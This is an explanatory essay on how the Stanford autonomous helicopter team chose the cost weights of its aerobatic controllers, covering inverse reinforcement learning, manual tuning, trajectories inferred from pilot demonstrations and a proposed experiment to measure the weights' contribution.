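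Obermayer and Muckler had this kind of trouble with data from human operators. They took published models of people performing tracking tasks and computed the weights for which each model would be optimal. Several weights came out negative, and every model in one set of eight had at least one negative weight. They suggested that people might be minimising something other than a quadratic cost, or that the published models left out signals the operators were using. When they added one such signal to a model, its negative weight disappeared. They had also ignored the operators' reaction delay, because their method couldn't handle it.

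Random mistakes by the pilot are easier to deal with than consistent ones. Palan and colleagues simulated an expert who followed an LQR controller but added random noise to each input. Ordinary curve fitting to a few demonstrations sometimes produced unstable controllers. When they required the fitted controller to be optimal for some quadratic cost, it was stable in every trial. They warn that the recovered Q and R may differ from the true ones even if the controller is exactly right. *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) notes that the same requirement can bias the result if the expert consistently departs from LQR. It adds that linear controllers are generally not enough to model human experts.

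Missing features cause a similar problem. Johnson and colleagues added terms to the true cost that none of the methods could represent. Their own method did best when these terms were small, but about as well as the 2004 algorithm when they were large.

A pilot's consistent limitation can produce the same flight data as a preference. A pilot who considers errors and inputs equally important, but can't react quickly enough to fly with a gain of 0.618, may fly with a gain of 0.270 instead. The formula then gives r = 10q, as it would for a pilot who wants to move the controls gently. Telling the two cases apart requires separate information about how fast the pilot can react.

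## How did the team choose the weights in 2006?

Abbeel and colleagues had to set 24 weights for the 2006 helicopter controllers, and they considered the right balance between the weights critical for flying well. Following the 2004 method, they first recorded a flight by a human pilot and used the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to find weights that would bring the controller's flying closer to the pilot's. But the weights the algorithm generated along the way were "often unsafe to fly on the helicopter", so the team chose the weights by hand, following what they called "the philosophy, but not the strict formulation" of the algorithm.

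### Adjusting the weights by hand

The team kept the loop of the 2004 algorithm but replaced the step that computes the weights. They compared the controller's flight with the pilot's and raised or lowered the weights on the features that differed most. For example, if the controller's heading varied more than the pilot's, they could raise the weight on heading error. They then computed a new controller and compared again.

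The one-dimensional example from the discussion of LQR shows how quickly this can work. The pilot in that example flies as if r = 10q, and a first controller with equal weights uses almost three times the pilot's squared input. If an engineer then quadruples r, the controller uses 55 percent more squared input than the pilot. Quadrupling r again makes it use 21 percent less than the pilot, and halving r then brings it within about 11 percent. With the same data, the 2004 algorithm starts by putting a negative weight on position error, which no engineer would do.

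Adjusting 24 weights with overlapping effects takes more judgement. The engineers have to decide which differences matter, how far to move each weight and when to stop. The 2004 algorithm recomputes every weight in each round, so successive controllers can be very different. An engineer who changes only a few weights at a time probably gets a controller similar to the last one, which is much safer if the last one flew.

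Abbeel and colleagues report that "the algorithm still converged in a small number of iterations". Here "the algorithm" means a procedure in which people chose the weights. The 2004 version has an exact stopping threshold, but the team gave none for the manual version, so "converged" may only mean that they were satisfied with the result. The 2004 proofs don't cover the manual version, because they depend on how the algorithm computes the weights.

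### Flips and rolls

For the flip, the team first chose the entries of the cost matrices Q and R by hand. It took them about an hour to get a controller that could flip indefinitely in the simulator. They don't mention using a pilot's flight during that hour, and flipping indefinitely in simulation doesn't require one.

On the real helicopter, this controller oscillated. The pilot's flips did not, so the team increased the penalty on changes in the inputs from one step to the next, which gave them their final controller. They describe this change as in accordance with the inverse reinforcement learning procedure.

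This is the only change to a specific weight that the team explicitly attributes to a comparison with the pilot. It affected at most four of the 24 weights, because each of the four inputs has one penalty on changes. As far as the published account goes, the other 20 kept their values from the hour of hand tuning. This order of events is compatible with the 2004 algorithm, which can start from any controller. But here the starting controller could already flip indefinitely in simulation, and only one kind of penalty still had to change.

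An engineer who had never seen the pilot fly might well have made the same correction. Oscillation is undesirable in almost any controller, and penalising changes in the inputs is a standard remedy, which the team had already used when earlier controllers switched their inputs too rapidly. But a flip needs some fast control movements, so it wasn't obvious how much of the activity was necessary. The pilot's flips showed that the helicopter could flip without oscillating.

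This comparison would have been hard to make with exact feature totals. The two-phase design penalised only unplanned changes in the inputs, and a pilot has no computed plan, so there is no obvious total for the pilot to compare with the controller's. The team may simply have seen that only one of the flights oscillated.

The team used the same cost matrices for the roll as for the flip. They report no separate tuning and no comparison with a pilot's roll. The same weights worked for rotations about two different axes, which suggests that they were not closely fitted to how the pilot flew a flip. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues described these early flips and rolls as reliable but only novice-level, and the funnels as expert-level.

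### Funnels

The 2006 paper gives error figures only for the tail-in funnel. The helicopter flew around a circle with a 5-metre radius at 5.3 metres per second, pitched back by about 30 degrees, and completed each circuit in about six seconds. Over twelve circuits, its root-mean-square errors were 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert pilots can fly this manoeuvre for one or two circuits at most. They describe the nose-in funnel as highly repeatable and difficult for a human pilot to match.

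The team also gives no separate account of how it chose the weights for the funnels. Its general description of recording a pilot and adjusting the weights over several rounds may apply mainly to funnels. The pilot had flown them to provide data for the dynamics model, so the team had suitable recordings for a comparison.

The first funnel controllers did not perform well enough, and the team twice refitted the dynamics model with data from test flights. The flips and rolls had not needed this refitting. Abbeel and colleagues do not report whether they also changed the weights between these attempts, so it is impossible to tell how much of any improvement in the funnels came from better weights and how much from a better model.

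The accuracy of the funnels also shows that the team was not trying to match the pilot in every respect. If the pilot's recording covered many circuits and had larger position errors than the controller's flight, position error would be one of the features that differed most. Applying the 2004 method literally would then mean lowering the weight on position error, which would make the controller's circles less accurate. The team presumably left such differences alone and used the pilot's flight as a minimum standard. If the recording covered only one or two good circuits, this conflict would not have arisen.

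### Why might the algorithm's weights have been unsafe?

Abbeel and colleagues do not explain why the weights were unsafe. Their other results and the mathematics of the algorithm suggest several possible causes, but these are inferences.

The units of the features could have skewed the weights. In its first round, the 2004 algorithm makes each weight proportional to the difference between the pilot's total for that feature and the controller's. Suppose the pilot's errors are 1 metre in position and 10 degrees in orientation, and the controller's are twice as large. The squared position errors differ by 3, but the squared orientation errors, measured in radians, differ by only 0.09. Position therefore gets about 33 times as much weight as orientation.

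With those weights, an error of one metre adds about a thousand times as much to the cost as an error of 10 degrees. A controller that minimised this cost could tilt the helicopter very steeply to correct a small drift. Abbeel and Ng's original features are less prone to this problem because they all lie between 0 and 1. The helicopter team could have rescaled the squared errors similarly, but they do not mention doing so.

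The handwritten target trajectories may also have distorted the comparison with the pilot. The error features measure distance from the target, but the pilot flew the manoeuvre without following the target's exact path or timing. In the tail-in funnel, a pilot who flew a perfect circle half a second behind the target would be off by about 2.6 metres in position and 30 degrees in heading. Both errors are larger than those of the autonomous funnel. With such data, the algorithm would tend to lower the weights on position and heading, as if the pilot cared little about either. In the funnels, a low weight on heading would have been dangerous, because large heading errors often made the controllers fail.

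In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues noted that even expert pilots drift unintentionally during aerobatics and that repeated demonstrations run at different speeds. Their later method for estimating trajectories corrected for both. In 2006, an algorithm that treated the recorded errors as intentional could have produced weights that reflected drift or poor timing rather than the pilot's preferences.

The most directly supported explanation is that the simulator was inaccurate. The 2004 algorithm computes the controller's feature totals in simulation, so it can miss problems that appear only in real flight. The team's simulator included sensor noise and the delay from filtering the sensor readings, yet a controller that could flip indefinitely in simulation oscillated on the real helicopter. If the oscillation did not appear in simulation, the controller's changes in input would not have stood out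 from the pilot's, and the algorithm would not have raised the penalty on those changes. Comparing the pilot's flight with a real autonomous flight reveals the problem, but only after someone has flown the faulty controller.

There may also have been few safe weight settings. Abbeel and colleagues reported in 2010 that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well with trajectories inferred from demonstrations, but often not with handwritten trajectories. In 2006, raising just the weight on accumulated position error often made the controllers unstable. An algorithm that changes all the weights at once could easily have moved outside the safe range, even if later rounds would have brought it back. On a helicopter, unlike in a driving simulator, a bad controller in an early round can cause a crash.

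The team probably didn't mean negative weights, which are a more extreme possibility. Their description of LQR requires Q and R to be positive semidefinite, so if the cost contains only squared terms, every weight must be zero or more. The team could therefore have rejected a negative weight before computing a controller. Their phrase "unsafe to fly" suggests that they had controllers that worked in some sense but were too risky for the aircraft.

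### Details missing from the 2006 paper

Abbeel and colleagues do not give the values of the 24 weights for any manoeuvre. They also omit the starting values for the funnels, the size of the adjustments and the exact number of rounds. They do not say which manoeuvre the pilot flew in the recording they used for the weights, or how long it lasted.

Even less is known about the algorithm's own weights. The team does not list any of them or explain how it judged them unsafe. It could have seen bad flights, found problems in simulation, or looked at the numbers and decided not to try them. The word "often" implies that some of the weights were safe, but the paper contains no flight or simulation results for them.

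The team published neither the pilot's feature totals nor the controllers', so readers cannot check how closely they matched. The team also didn't publish the algorithm's weights, so readers cannot tell whether the engineers made small safety corrections to them or ended up with something quite different. The paper doesn't compare the method with an engineer tuning the weights without a pilot's flight, so how much time or accuracy the flight contributed is unknown.

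Other records from the period may contain more detail, most likely Abbeel's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Apprenticeship Learning and Reinforcement Learning with Application to Robotic Control*, and the presentation and poster on the helicopter work that Stanford University lists for a December 2006 conference.

### How the team summarised its method

In the abstract of the 2006 paper, Abbeel and colleagues write that a pilot flew the helicopter "to help us find" a dynamics model and a reward function. This is accurate, because "help" allows for the engineers' part in choosing the weights. In the conclusion, the team makes a stronger claim, saying it used apprenticeship learning algorithms, which take advantage of an expert's demonstration, "to determine the reward function and to learn the model".

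That wording is partly fair. The team started with an apprenticeship learning algorithm, and its central idea of comparing a controller with an expert one feature at a time guided their adjustments. They were also open about the change of method. They state in the main text, in the section on trade-offs in the reward function, that the algorithm's weights were often unsafe, and they include the hour of hand tuning in their account of the flip.

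A computer fitted the dynamics model to flight data, but people chose the reward function's features, wrote its target trajectories and chose its final weights. Someone who read only the conclusion could easily think that an algorithm had produced the whole reward function from a demonstration.

Later summaries also left out the manual step. The introduction to *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control* lists "reward parameters" among the things the team had learned from demonstrations, without mentioning that they had chosen any by hand. A diagram in lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng's work shows the reward function being learned from the "teacher's flight", and slides on the flips and funnels follow it.

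A Stanford University page of the group's videos presents the helicopter only as an application of apprenticeship learning and reinforcement learning in general. The page illustrates the 2004 algorithm with videos of simulated highway driving.

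## What happened to the weights in the work of 2008 to 2010?

After 2006, the team kept a quadratic cost function but used the pilot's flights to set its target trajectory instead of its weights. The engineers had previously written the trajectory by hand. They now chose the weights themselves and said little about the choice. The change came within a year. Stanford University's list of project videos dates the original flips, rolls and funnels to November 2006, flips and rolls from a single demonstration to June 2007, and flips and tic-tocs from several demonstrations to September 2007.

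### One intended path from several flights

A controller that follows a single demonstration can at best repeat that flight, including its mistakes, as Coates, Abbeel and Ng point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*. Simply averaging several flights doesn't work, because the pilot flies each one at a slightly different speed, so the same clock time falls at different points in the manoeuvre, and the average of several flyable paths may not be flyable itself.

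The 2008 method assumes that the pilot had one path in mind and that every recorded flight is a flawed copy of it. The team gave the algorithm about five good flights of each manoeuvre. For each flight, the model is

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + δ(j) + noise

Here y(j) is the j-th recorded state and control inputs, and z is the intended path, which also includes states and inputs. The index τ(j) is the point on the path that the pilot had reached. It can advance by one, two or three points at a time, so a flight can run slower or faster than intended. The term δ(j) is a slow drift in position. The path must also roughly obey the dynamics model, after a correction for the model's consistent errors across the demonstrations. The computer alternates between estimating the path for a given alignment of the flights and improving the alignment for a given path.

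Some of the path came from explicit advice. The team told the algorithm that the helicopter should stay in one place during flips, rolls and tic-tocs, and, for the first airshow, that each loop should lie in a vertical plane. They gave no advice about how round the loops should be, but the inferred loops were still rounder and more consistent than the pilot's.

The cost function in Coates and colleagues' 2008 paper penalises departures from the inferred path, from the intended control inputs and from the intended changes in those inputs. Because the inferred path already contains the pilot's intended inputs, the function does not penalise fast movements that belong to the manoeuvre. In 2006, avoiding that penalty had required a separate planning phase.

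### Why many different weights worked

In the procedure that Abbeel and colleagues set out in 2010, the engineers choose a reward function after the algorithm has inferred the path. If the helicopter then flies badly, they add the new flight data to the dynamics model and run the optimiser again, without revisiting the choice of reward function. In 2006, by contrast, the team had fixed the oscillating flip by raising a weight.

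The team found that "a fairly wide range of reward functions" worked with inferred paths but often not with handwritten ones, likely because an inferred path was very close to one the helicopter could fly. They don't list the reward functions they tried or compare flights under different ones, so it is unclear how wide the range was.

The mathematics supports their explanation. Let e(t) be the error from the target and v(t) the difference between the actual and intended inputs. Close to the target,

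e(t+1) = A e(t) + B v(t) + d(t)

where d(t) is the amount by which the target violates the dynamics at that step. If the target is flyable, d(t) is always zero, and a helicopter that starts on the target can stay there with no error and no extra input. This flight has a cost of zero whatever the weights are. No flight can cost less, so every set of positive weights leads to the same flight. If d(t) isn't zero, the helicopter can't avoid some error or extra input, and the weights determine how much of each it accepts.

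In the earlier example of hovering in a wind, two sets of weights left the helicopter at different distances from its target position because the target attitude was level. If the target attitude includes the 5-degree lean that the wind requires, both controllers hold the helicopter exactly at the target position. A path inferred from real flights tends to include the tilts and thrust that a manoeuvre needs, because the pilot couldn't have flown it without them.

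Leaving out the intended inputs can also make the weights matter more. In the one-dimensional example, where x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), suppose that the target switches between +1 and −1 at every step, like a crude tic-toc. Following it takes inputs of 2 in alternating directions. If the target includes these inputs, the controller follows it exactly under any positive weights. If the intended input is zero instead, the controller has to trade position error against effort, and its best swing is only q/(q + 4r) times as wide as the target's:

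| Input weight | Swing, as a share of the target's |
|---|---|
| r = 0.01q | 96% |
| r = 0.1q | 71% |
| r = q | 20% |

With the second target, an engineer would need a very small r to get a full swing. But a small r produces high gains, which make noise and delay more troublesome.

Even with a flyable target, the weights affect how the helicopter recovers from a gust or an error in the model. With a steady, unmodelled push of 1 per step, the controllers in the earlier table had lasting errors between 1.6 and 10.5. These errors are proportional to the push, so if a better model accounts for nine tenths of it, the gap between the smallest and largest errors shrinks from 8.9 to 0.89. The later work improved both the dynamics model and the target, and both improvements may have widened the range of weights that worked.

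The optimiser's behaviour is further evidence that the inferred paths were close to flyable. In 2006, the optimiser had to start from a simulation that pulled the helicopter towards the handwritten target. By 2010, starting this way made little difference for the usual airshows. The path and the model corrections came from the same demonstrations, so the helicopter could in principle follow the path exactly in simulation. A single LQR calculation was then enough, and the team flew successfully that way.

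The Stanford team still normally repeated the calculation, because new flight data changed the model and the old path might no longer be exactly flyable under the new model. Inferring the path again would have taken several minutes between flights, while updating the model and controller took only seconds.

The tic-toc shows how much trouble a bad target trajectory could cause. The team tried extensively to fly it with a handwritten trajectory and failed every time, but with an inferred trajectory the helicopter flew it on the first attempt. The team doesn't report which weights it tried with the handwritten trajectory, so other weights might have worked.

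Some weights could still cause trouble, such as a high weight on accumulated position error. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues suggested that this weight might make controllers unstable because the helicopter can directly correct a position error only along its rotor axis, which changes direction as the helicopter turns. During a flip, the rotor may therefore point the wrong way to correct an error that built up a moment earlier.

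### Two meanings of "learning the reward"

The team's terminology became less consistent as its method changed. In their two-page abstract, Coates and colleagues distinguish inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates weights, from their own approach, in which a trajectory defines the reward. By 2010, the team was describing the trajectory method both as learning a reward function and as learning a "task specification".

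The algebra allows both descriptions. If s is the helicopter's state and s\* is the target state, the cost of the state error is

(s − s\*)ᵀ Q (s − s\*) = sᵀQs − 2 s\*ᵀQs + s\*ᵀQs\*

The last term doesn't depend on the helicopter's state. Q determines how steeply the cost rises with each kind of error, and s\* determines where the cost is lowest, so learning either one means learning part of the reward function.

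The target also contains far more numbers than the 24 weights of 2006. At 20 steps a second, a 30-second manoeuvre with 12 state quantities and four inputs has 9,600 target values. By this count, the later method took much more of the reward function from the pilot than recovering the weights could have.

But inverse reinforcement learning can learn the pilot's unintended drift as a preference, while the trajectory method models drift as an error and tries to remove it. The trajectory method's interpretation was better for flips, because the pilot knew that the helicopter should stay in one place but found it hard to keep it there.

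The commentary *Technical Perspective* makes the broader claim that the right penalties for deviations are implicit in the expert's behaviour "and its variability". The 2008 algorithm estimates how widely the recorded flights scatter around the intended path. An engineer could use these estimates to set the weights, giving the largest weights to the errors that vary least. But Coates and colleagues don't describe doing so, and use the estimates only to infer the path. Weights based on scatter could also repeat the mistake with the flips, since a quantity may vary widely because it is hard to control.

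### The engine-off landing and chaos

The landing without engine power has three phases, and the team took most of the targets from the pilot's flights. For the glide, the targets were a forward speed of 8 metres a second, a descent of 5 metres a second and a rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions a minute, all typical of the pilot's glides. The flare started 9 metres above the ground and followed the pilot's best demonstration, slowed down so that it ended with no horizontal speed. In the last phase, which started half a metre above the ground, the target was level flight at zero velocity, and the helicopter sank gently as the rotor slowed.

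The engineers slowed the flare because the pilot and the computer had different abilities. The pilot judged height better, and preferred to come in fast and convert forward speed into rotor speed at the right moment. The computer measured rotor speed more accurately and could maintain it during the descent, so it needed less forward speed. An algorithm that inferred goals from the landings could have wrongly treated the pilot's high forward speed as one of them.

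For the chaos manoeuvre, the team started from the pilot's demonstrations of ordinary flips on the spot. They removed rotation about the vertical axis from both the target and the dynamics model, and chose the rate of spin themselves. One controller calculated how the rotor should turn, ignoring which way the nose pointed, and separate controllers for each axis produced that motion. The first controller's cost function penalised every control input, which also stopped the controller from using the input that had no effect in the simplified model.

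Abbeel and colleagues specify what the cost function penalised or ignored for both manoeuvres, but not the weights or how they chose them. They don't mention comparing feature totals with those from a pilot's landing or chaos. Stanford University's project page lists a separate 2008 paper on the landings, which may have more detail.

### A later account of how to recover the weights

Members of the team returned to the weights in an encyclopedia entry on autonomous helicopter flight. They write that a pilot's demonstrations can supply both a good target trajectory and good weights for deviations from it, and that inverse reinforcement learning can recover the weights. In their procedure, the engineer adds up each feature over one recorded demonstration and compares the totals with the autonomous controller's. If the pilot does better on a feature, the engineer raises its weight.

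This procedure is much closer to the manual adjustments of 2006 than to the 2004 algorithm. It gives no formula for the size of each increase and no threshold for stopping. As described, it only raises weights, so a weight that starts positive can't become negative. Negative weights were a serious problem when the 2004 algorithm worked with squared errors.

The rule can also produce a controller that is better than the pilot. In the earlier example, the pilot wastes input and has a total squared position error of 2.140 and a total squared input of 0.359. A controller with equal weights has totals of 1.171 and 0.447, so the pilot does better only on input. Raising r to 1.7q brings the controller's totals to 1.29 and 0.358, so it has 40 percent less squared position error than the pilot and uses about the same input. The pilot no longer does better on either feature, so the rule requires no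 further change to the weights.

A pilot may keep the controls steadier than the controller does because the pilot anticipates better or the controller works from delayed measurements, although the rule assumes that a pilot who does better on a feature values it more. Raising the penalty on control changes may still help in that case, but the new weight partly makes up for the controller's limitations.

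Of the team's own work, the entry says only that the method helped to "guide the choice of reward" for many manoeuvres during flight testing, and it cites the 2006 work, the engine-off landings and the 2008 aerobatics. Engineers could still have made the final choice, as they did in 2006. The entry also includes the 2008 aerobatics among the work that used pilot comparisons, although Coates and colleagues mention none in their 2008 paper. If many weights already worked with the inferred trajectories, the team may have needed only a few informal comparisons. The entry gives no weights, feature totals or examples of a weight that changed after a comparison.

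## How much of the aerobatics result came from the weights?

Every controller in the project needed workable weights, a dynamics model, a target trajectory and an optimiser, and a bad enough version of any of these would have crashed the helicopter. It is more useful to ask how much worse the helicopter would have flown if the engineers had set the weights without looking at a pilot's flight. The team never tested this, but it did test several other changes, and the results give some idea of how much the weights could have contributed.

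### The published comparisons

The table lists the changes whose effects the team reported. "Local models" are dynamics models that the team fitted separately to each stretch of a manoeuvre.

| Component | What changed | What the team found | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path and model, rolls | Inferred path and local models instead of a handwritten path and one general model | Position spread fell from about 4.6 m to 2.3 m, with lower collective input | Optimiser, command rate, parts of the cost function, possibly the weights |
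| Path and model, flips | Same as for rolls | Better position and lower collective input, without figures | Same as for rolls |
| Path and model, tic-toc | Same as for rolls | Repeated failures with the old approach, success on the first attempt with the new one | Same as for rolls |
| Dynamics model, first airshow | Data from autonomous flights added | Root-mean-square position error fell from 3.29 m to 1.75 m | Nothing reported |
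| Horizon, second airshow | 0, 1 or 2 seconds | All three completed the airshow in calm air, at higher cost for shorter horizons | Nothing reported |
| Cost terms, funnels | Accumulated heading error added | Heading error fell from 20–40 degrees to 15 degrees | Nothing reported |
| Cost weights, flips | Higher penalty on changes in input | The team accepted the controller, without giving figures | Nothing reported |
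| Sensor filter settings | Learned from data instead of tuned by hand | Significantly better performance, without figures | Nothing reported |
| Source of the cost weights | Pilot's flight used or not used | No comparison | – |

No experiment compares learned weights with hand-set weights while everything else stays the same, so the contribution of inferring the weights is unmeasured.

### Rolls in 2006 and 2008

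Coates and colleagues compared their rolls with those from 2006 by measuring how far the helicopter strayed in the plane at right angles to the axis of rotation. The standard deviation halved, from about 4.6 metres to about 2.3. The new controller also used less collective pitch, which the team treats as a rough measure of energy. Coates and colleagues say the earlier work differed from theirs in using handwritten target trajectories and a single dynamics model for the whole manoeuvre.

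The 2008 controller had changed in other ways too. It used receding-horizon control, sent commands twice as often, and measured control inputs against the pilot's intended inputs instead of a computed plan. A helicopter that rolls once every two seconds turns 18 degrees between commands at the old rate and 9 degrees at the new one.

Position sensing may have differed too. According to Abbeel and colleagues, the 2006 team first used a cluster of satellite receivers that measured velocity during flips and rolls, and later switched to ground cameras accurate to about 25 centimetres. They don't say which system they used for the rolls in the comparison. Neither paper gives its cost weights, so those may also have changed.

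Better weights alone could have halved the spread in the one-dimensional example from the discussion of LQR. Suppose that a random push disturbs the helicopter at every step. Lowering the input weight from r = 100q to about r = 2.3q halves the typical position error, but it also makes the typical control input 2.5 times as large. If a better model instead predicts enough of the disturbance to halve the unexpected part, the error and the input needed to correct it both halve, with no change in the weights.

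In the real rolls, position spread and collective input both fell, which looks more like the effect of a better model or trajectory than of new weights. This isn't conclusive, because collective is only one of the four inputs, and better weights can reduce both error and input if the old controller was oscillating. Severe oscillation is a less likely explanation, though, because the team had already penalised rapid input changes in 2006.

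### The tic-toc and the horizon tests

The tic-toc shows the clearest contrast between the old and new approaches, because the old one never produced a successful flight of it. The manoeuvre links pitch angle, horizontal motion, vertical motion and thrust so closely that the team found it extremely difficult to write a flyable path by hand. The failed attempts used a handwritten path and the 2006 optimiser. The successful one used an inferred path, local models and the receding-horizon version of the optimiser. As with rolls, several things changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

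A separate test rules out one part of the new optimiser, solving the control problem again in flight, as the main cause. In 2010 Abbeel and colleagues reported flying their second airshow repeatedly with horizons of two seconds, one second and zero. With a horizon of zero, the computer used the gains it had prepared before take-off, as in 2006. The helicopter completed the airshow in all three cases, in winds below 8 kilometres an hour. The airshow included two kinds of tic-toc as well as flips and rolls on the spot. Given an inferred path and a good model, the helicopter could therefore fly a tic-toc in calm air without that in-flight step.

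Receding-horizon control still improved the flying. The total cost of a flight was significantly higher with shorter horizons, although the team doesn't say by how much. The size of the increase would be hard to interpret without the weights anyway, since a higher cost could mean larger position errors or only rougher use of the controls.

Wind made the difference more obvious. In winds of about 32 kilometres an hour, the receding-horizon controller completed manoeuvres that were impossible without it. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed the helicopter so far away that it had to turn inward by 90 degrees to get back. Gains prepared on the ground would not have suited that situation, whatever the weights.

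The two-second horizon was a compromise. In simulation, the helicopter usually got about 80 percent of the way back to its target in that time. Five seconds would have been ideal, but the computer had only a twentieth of a second between commands, and the hardest manoeuvres gained more from extra rounds of optimisation than from a longer horizon.

### Updating the model

The airshow errors are the best evidence for the effect of a single component. On the first autonomous flight of the first airshow, the root-mean-square position error was 3.29 metres. After the team added data from its autonomous flights to the dynamics model and computed new controllers, the error fell by 47 percent, to 1.75 metres.

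The target trajectory was the same, and so were the weights if the team followed its published procedure. The gains changed because they also depend on the model.

The team doesn't give the number of updates or the wind on each flight, and it reports only one error for each stage, with no range over repeated flights. Still, a better model apparently cut the airshow error by almost as large a fraction as all the changes between 2006 and 2008 cut the spread in the rolls.

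### Indirect evidence that the weights mattered less

The team found that many reward functions worked with inferred trajectories, which suggests that the exact weights were not very important in the later flights. The speed of the later work suggests the same. In 2006 the team spent about an hour on the cost matrices for the flip alone, before the first test flight. By 2010 it could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. That left little time for setting weights, so the team probably reused earlier values or found acceptable ones quickly.

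An earlier helicopter project also succeeded without inferring weights from a pilot. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues describe a controller for a 3.6-metre Yamaha helicopter. They used a pilot's flights to fit the dynamics model, but chose the weights on position, heading and velocity to give the terms in the cost roughly the same order of magnitude. They also penalised large control inputs. The controller kept the helicopter stable on its first flight, and in a comparison it hovered more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha.

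This rule for choosing weights accounts for the errors' different units, and an engineer needs only a rough idea of each error's size to apply it.

Hovering is much easier than a flip, though, and the form of the controller also helped. Ng and colleagues used simple reasoning to choose which errors should affect which controls, and the computer adjusted only the strengths of those connections. LQR can connect every error to every control, so poor weights can cause problems in more ways. The Yamaha flights therefore show that simple hand-set weights can work for a helicopter, but not that they would have worked for aerobatics.

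### The best case for the weights

In 2006 Abbeel and colleagues called the correct trade-off between the features "critical" for flying well. Their judgement deserves some credence, since they had presumably just spent months watching controllers fail. They also wrote their trajectories by hand, so the weights influenced the flight more than they did later.

The funnels are the strongest example. The team judged them to be at expert level already in 2006, when it was using a handwritten path, a single dynamics model and no receding-horizon control, so the later improvements can't explain that success. If the team chose the funnel weights by comparing the controller with a pilot, as its general description implies, the comparison may have contributed a great deal to it.

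But a funnel is one of the easier aerobatic paths to write by hand. The helicopter flies a steady circle, so its pitch angle follows from a short formula, θ = arctan(v²/(rg)), where v is the speed, r the radius and g the acceleration due to gravity. The handwritten path was probably much closer to flyable than those for flips or tic-tocs. The funnels also needed two rounds of model updates and the term for accumulated heading error, so the weights don't account for the whole result.

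Comparing the controller's flight with a pilot's may have saved the team time and reduced risk, even if it didn't improve the final accuracy. When the flip oscillated, the team used the comparison to decide which weight to raise. Without it, an engineer might have needed several more test flights, each of which could have destroyed the helicopter if the controller was bad.

The benefit could also have carried over to later work. If the engineers started from the 2006 weights when they set weights by hand in 2008, a pilot's flight had already influenced the new weights. The later finding about a wide range of reward functions has a similar limitation, because experienced engineers chose which ones to try. A range that looks wide to them may still exclude most of the settings a beginner would choose.

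Learning improved on hand tuning in another part of the same system, the Kalman filter that combines sensor readings into an estimate of the helicopter's state. The filter's variances determine how much each sensor and the filter's own predictions influence the estimate. Abbeel and colleagues got reasonable estimates by tuning these variances by hand, but variances learned from flight data worked significantly better, especially during fast rotation. The engineers' hand-tuned cost weights may likewise have been adequate but not the best available.

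Learning the cost weights differs from learning the filter's variances because recorded flights contain direct evidence only about the variances. An algorithm can check how well the filter accounts for the sensor readings, but it can't read the right weights directly from a flight that the pilot's limitations also shaped.

Members of the group continued to work on learning weights. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (2008), Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues infer the trade-offs between costs from a few demonstrations and use them to guide a robotic car. In motion planning, the costs help determine the car's path, whereas the later helicopter controllers already had a path to follow. The group's continued interest is therefore consistent with the weights playing a smaller role in the later helicopter work.

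The weights probably mattered more in 2006 than in the later airshows, where the inferred paths and better models seem to have produced most of the improvement. The original inverse reinforcement learning algorithm deserves the least credit, since the team chose the final weights by hand. The comparison with the pilot deserves more, but its contribution could be anywhere from almost nothing to preventing several crashes.

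### The missing experiment

To measure the contribution, researchers would need to keep the aircraft, dynamics model, target trajectory, cost terms and optimiser the same, and change only the source of the weights. They could compare four sources:

- a simple rule that gives each cost term a similar size, with no further tuning
- engineers who can watch the controller fly but have no access to a pilot's recording
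- engineers who can also compare the controller with a pilot, as in 2006
- an algorithm that learns from the pilot and keeps every weight non-negative

Both groups of engineers would have to be given the same amount of time and the same number of test flights. The difference between their results would show what the pilot's recording adds to hand tuning. Comparing the algorithm's results with those of the engineers who have the recording would show whether the algorithm adds anything more.

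The researchers should agree beforehand to compare the controllers on position error, heading error, control effort and the number of times the safety pilot has to take over. The cost function would be a poor measure of success, because each controller is designed to do well under its own weights. The researchers should also count the test flights each group needs to reach a given standard, in case the pilot's recording saves time without making the final controller more accurate.

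Each group would have to repeat the task with a handwritten trajectory and an inferred one. If the explanation for the wide range of workable weights is correct, the source of the weights should matter more with the handwritten trajectory. A test with only inferred trajectories could show no benefit and still be weak evidence about the 2006 flips.

The number of flights would be manageable. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two averages is to use about 16(σ/δ)² flights per group, where σ is the typical variation between flights and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If both are 0.3 metres, that is 16 flights for each source of weights and each trajectory, or 128 in total. The Stanford team could run several tests on one tank of fuel, which lasted about eight minutes.

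Engineers are harder to sample than flights. Sixteen flights with one engineer's weights would measure that engineer's skill precisely but show little about hand tuning in general. Each group would need several engineers, preferably with similar experience and no knowledge of the weights the Stanford team used.

### Running the test in simulation

A less demanding version could use the team's public flight logs. Abbeel and colleagues describe recordings from August 2008 of a human pilot flying flips, loops, tic-tocs and chaos, along with gentler flights that cover a wide range of motions. The logs contain sensor readings, the pilot's control inputs and estimates of the helicopter's state. These data are enough to fit a dynamics model, calculate a pilot's feature totals and, where the pilot repeated a manoeuvre, infer a target trajectory.

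The dataset contains no autonomous flights, so researchers can't use it to reconstruct the weights the team tried or to check why some were unsafe. It also comes from a different model of helicopter, a Synergy N9, while the 2006 and 2008 papers describe an XCell Tempest. A simulation based on the logs would test the general method rather than repeat the original experiment.

To test the weights in simulation, researchers would have to use different models to design the controller and to simulate the flight. Abbeel and colleagues found that their controllers flew almost perfectly when the two models were the same, so nearly any positive weights might look good in such a test. For a fairer simulation, researchers could fit the controller's model to some of the flights and the simulator to others, then add wind, sensor noise and delay.

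Even then, the simulator could miss the failures that matter most, as the team's simulator apparently did with the first flip controller. The pilot's recordings show how the helicopter responded to the pilot's inputs, but a poorly weighted controller may use the controls in ways no pilot would. For the landings without engine power, though, the team's simulated flights matched the real ones fairly closely.

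Researchers could also use a ready-made simulator. Hayat's *Helicopter Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* used one from the 2014 Reinforcement Learning Competition to train a controller for aerobatic trajectories. Different groups could test their weights in that simulator under identical conditions, but they would still need a pilot's flights for comparison, flown either in the simulator or in an aircraft that it represents well.

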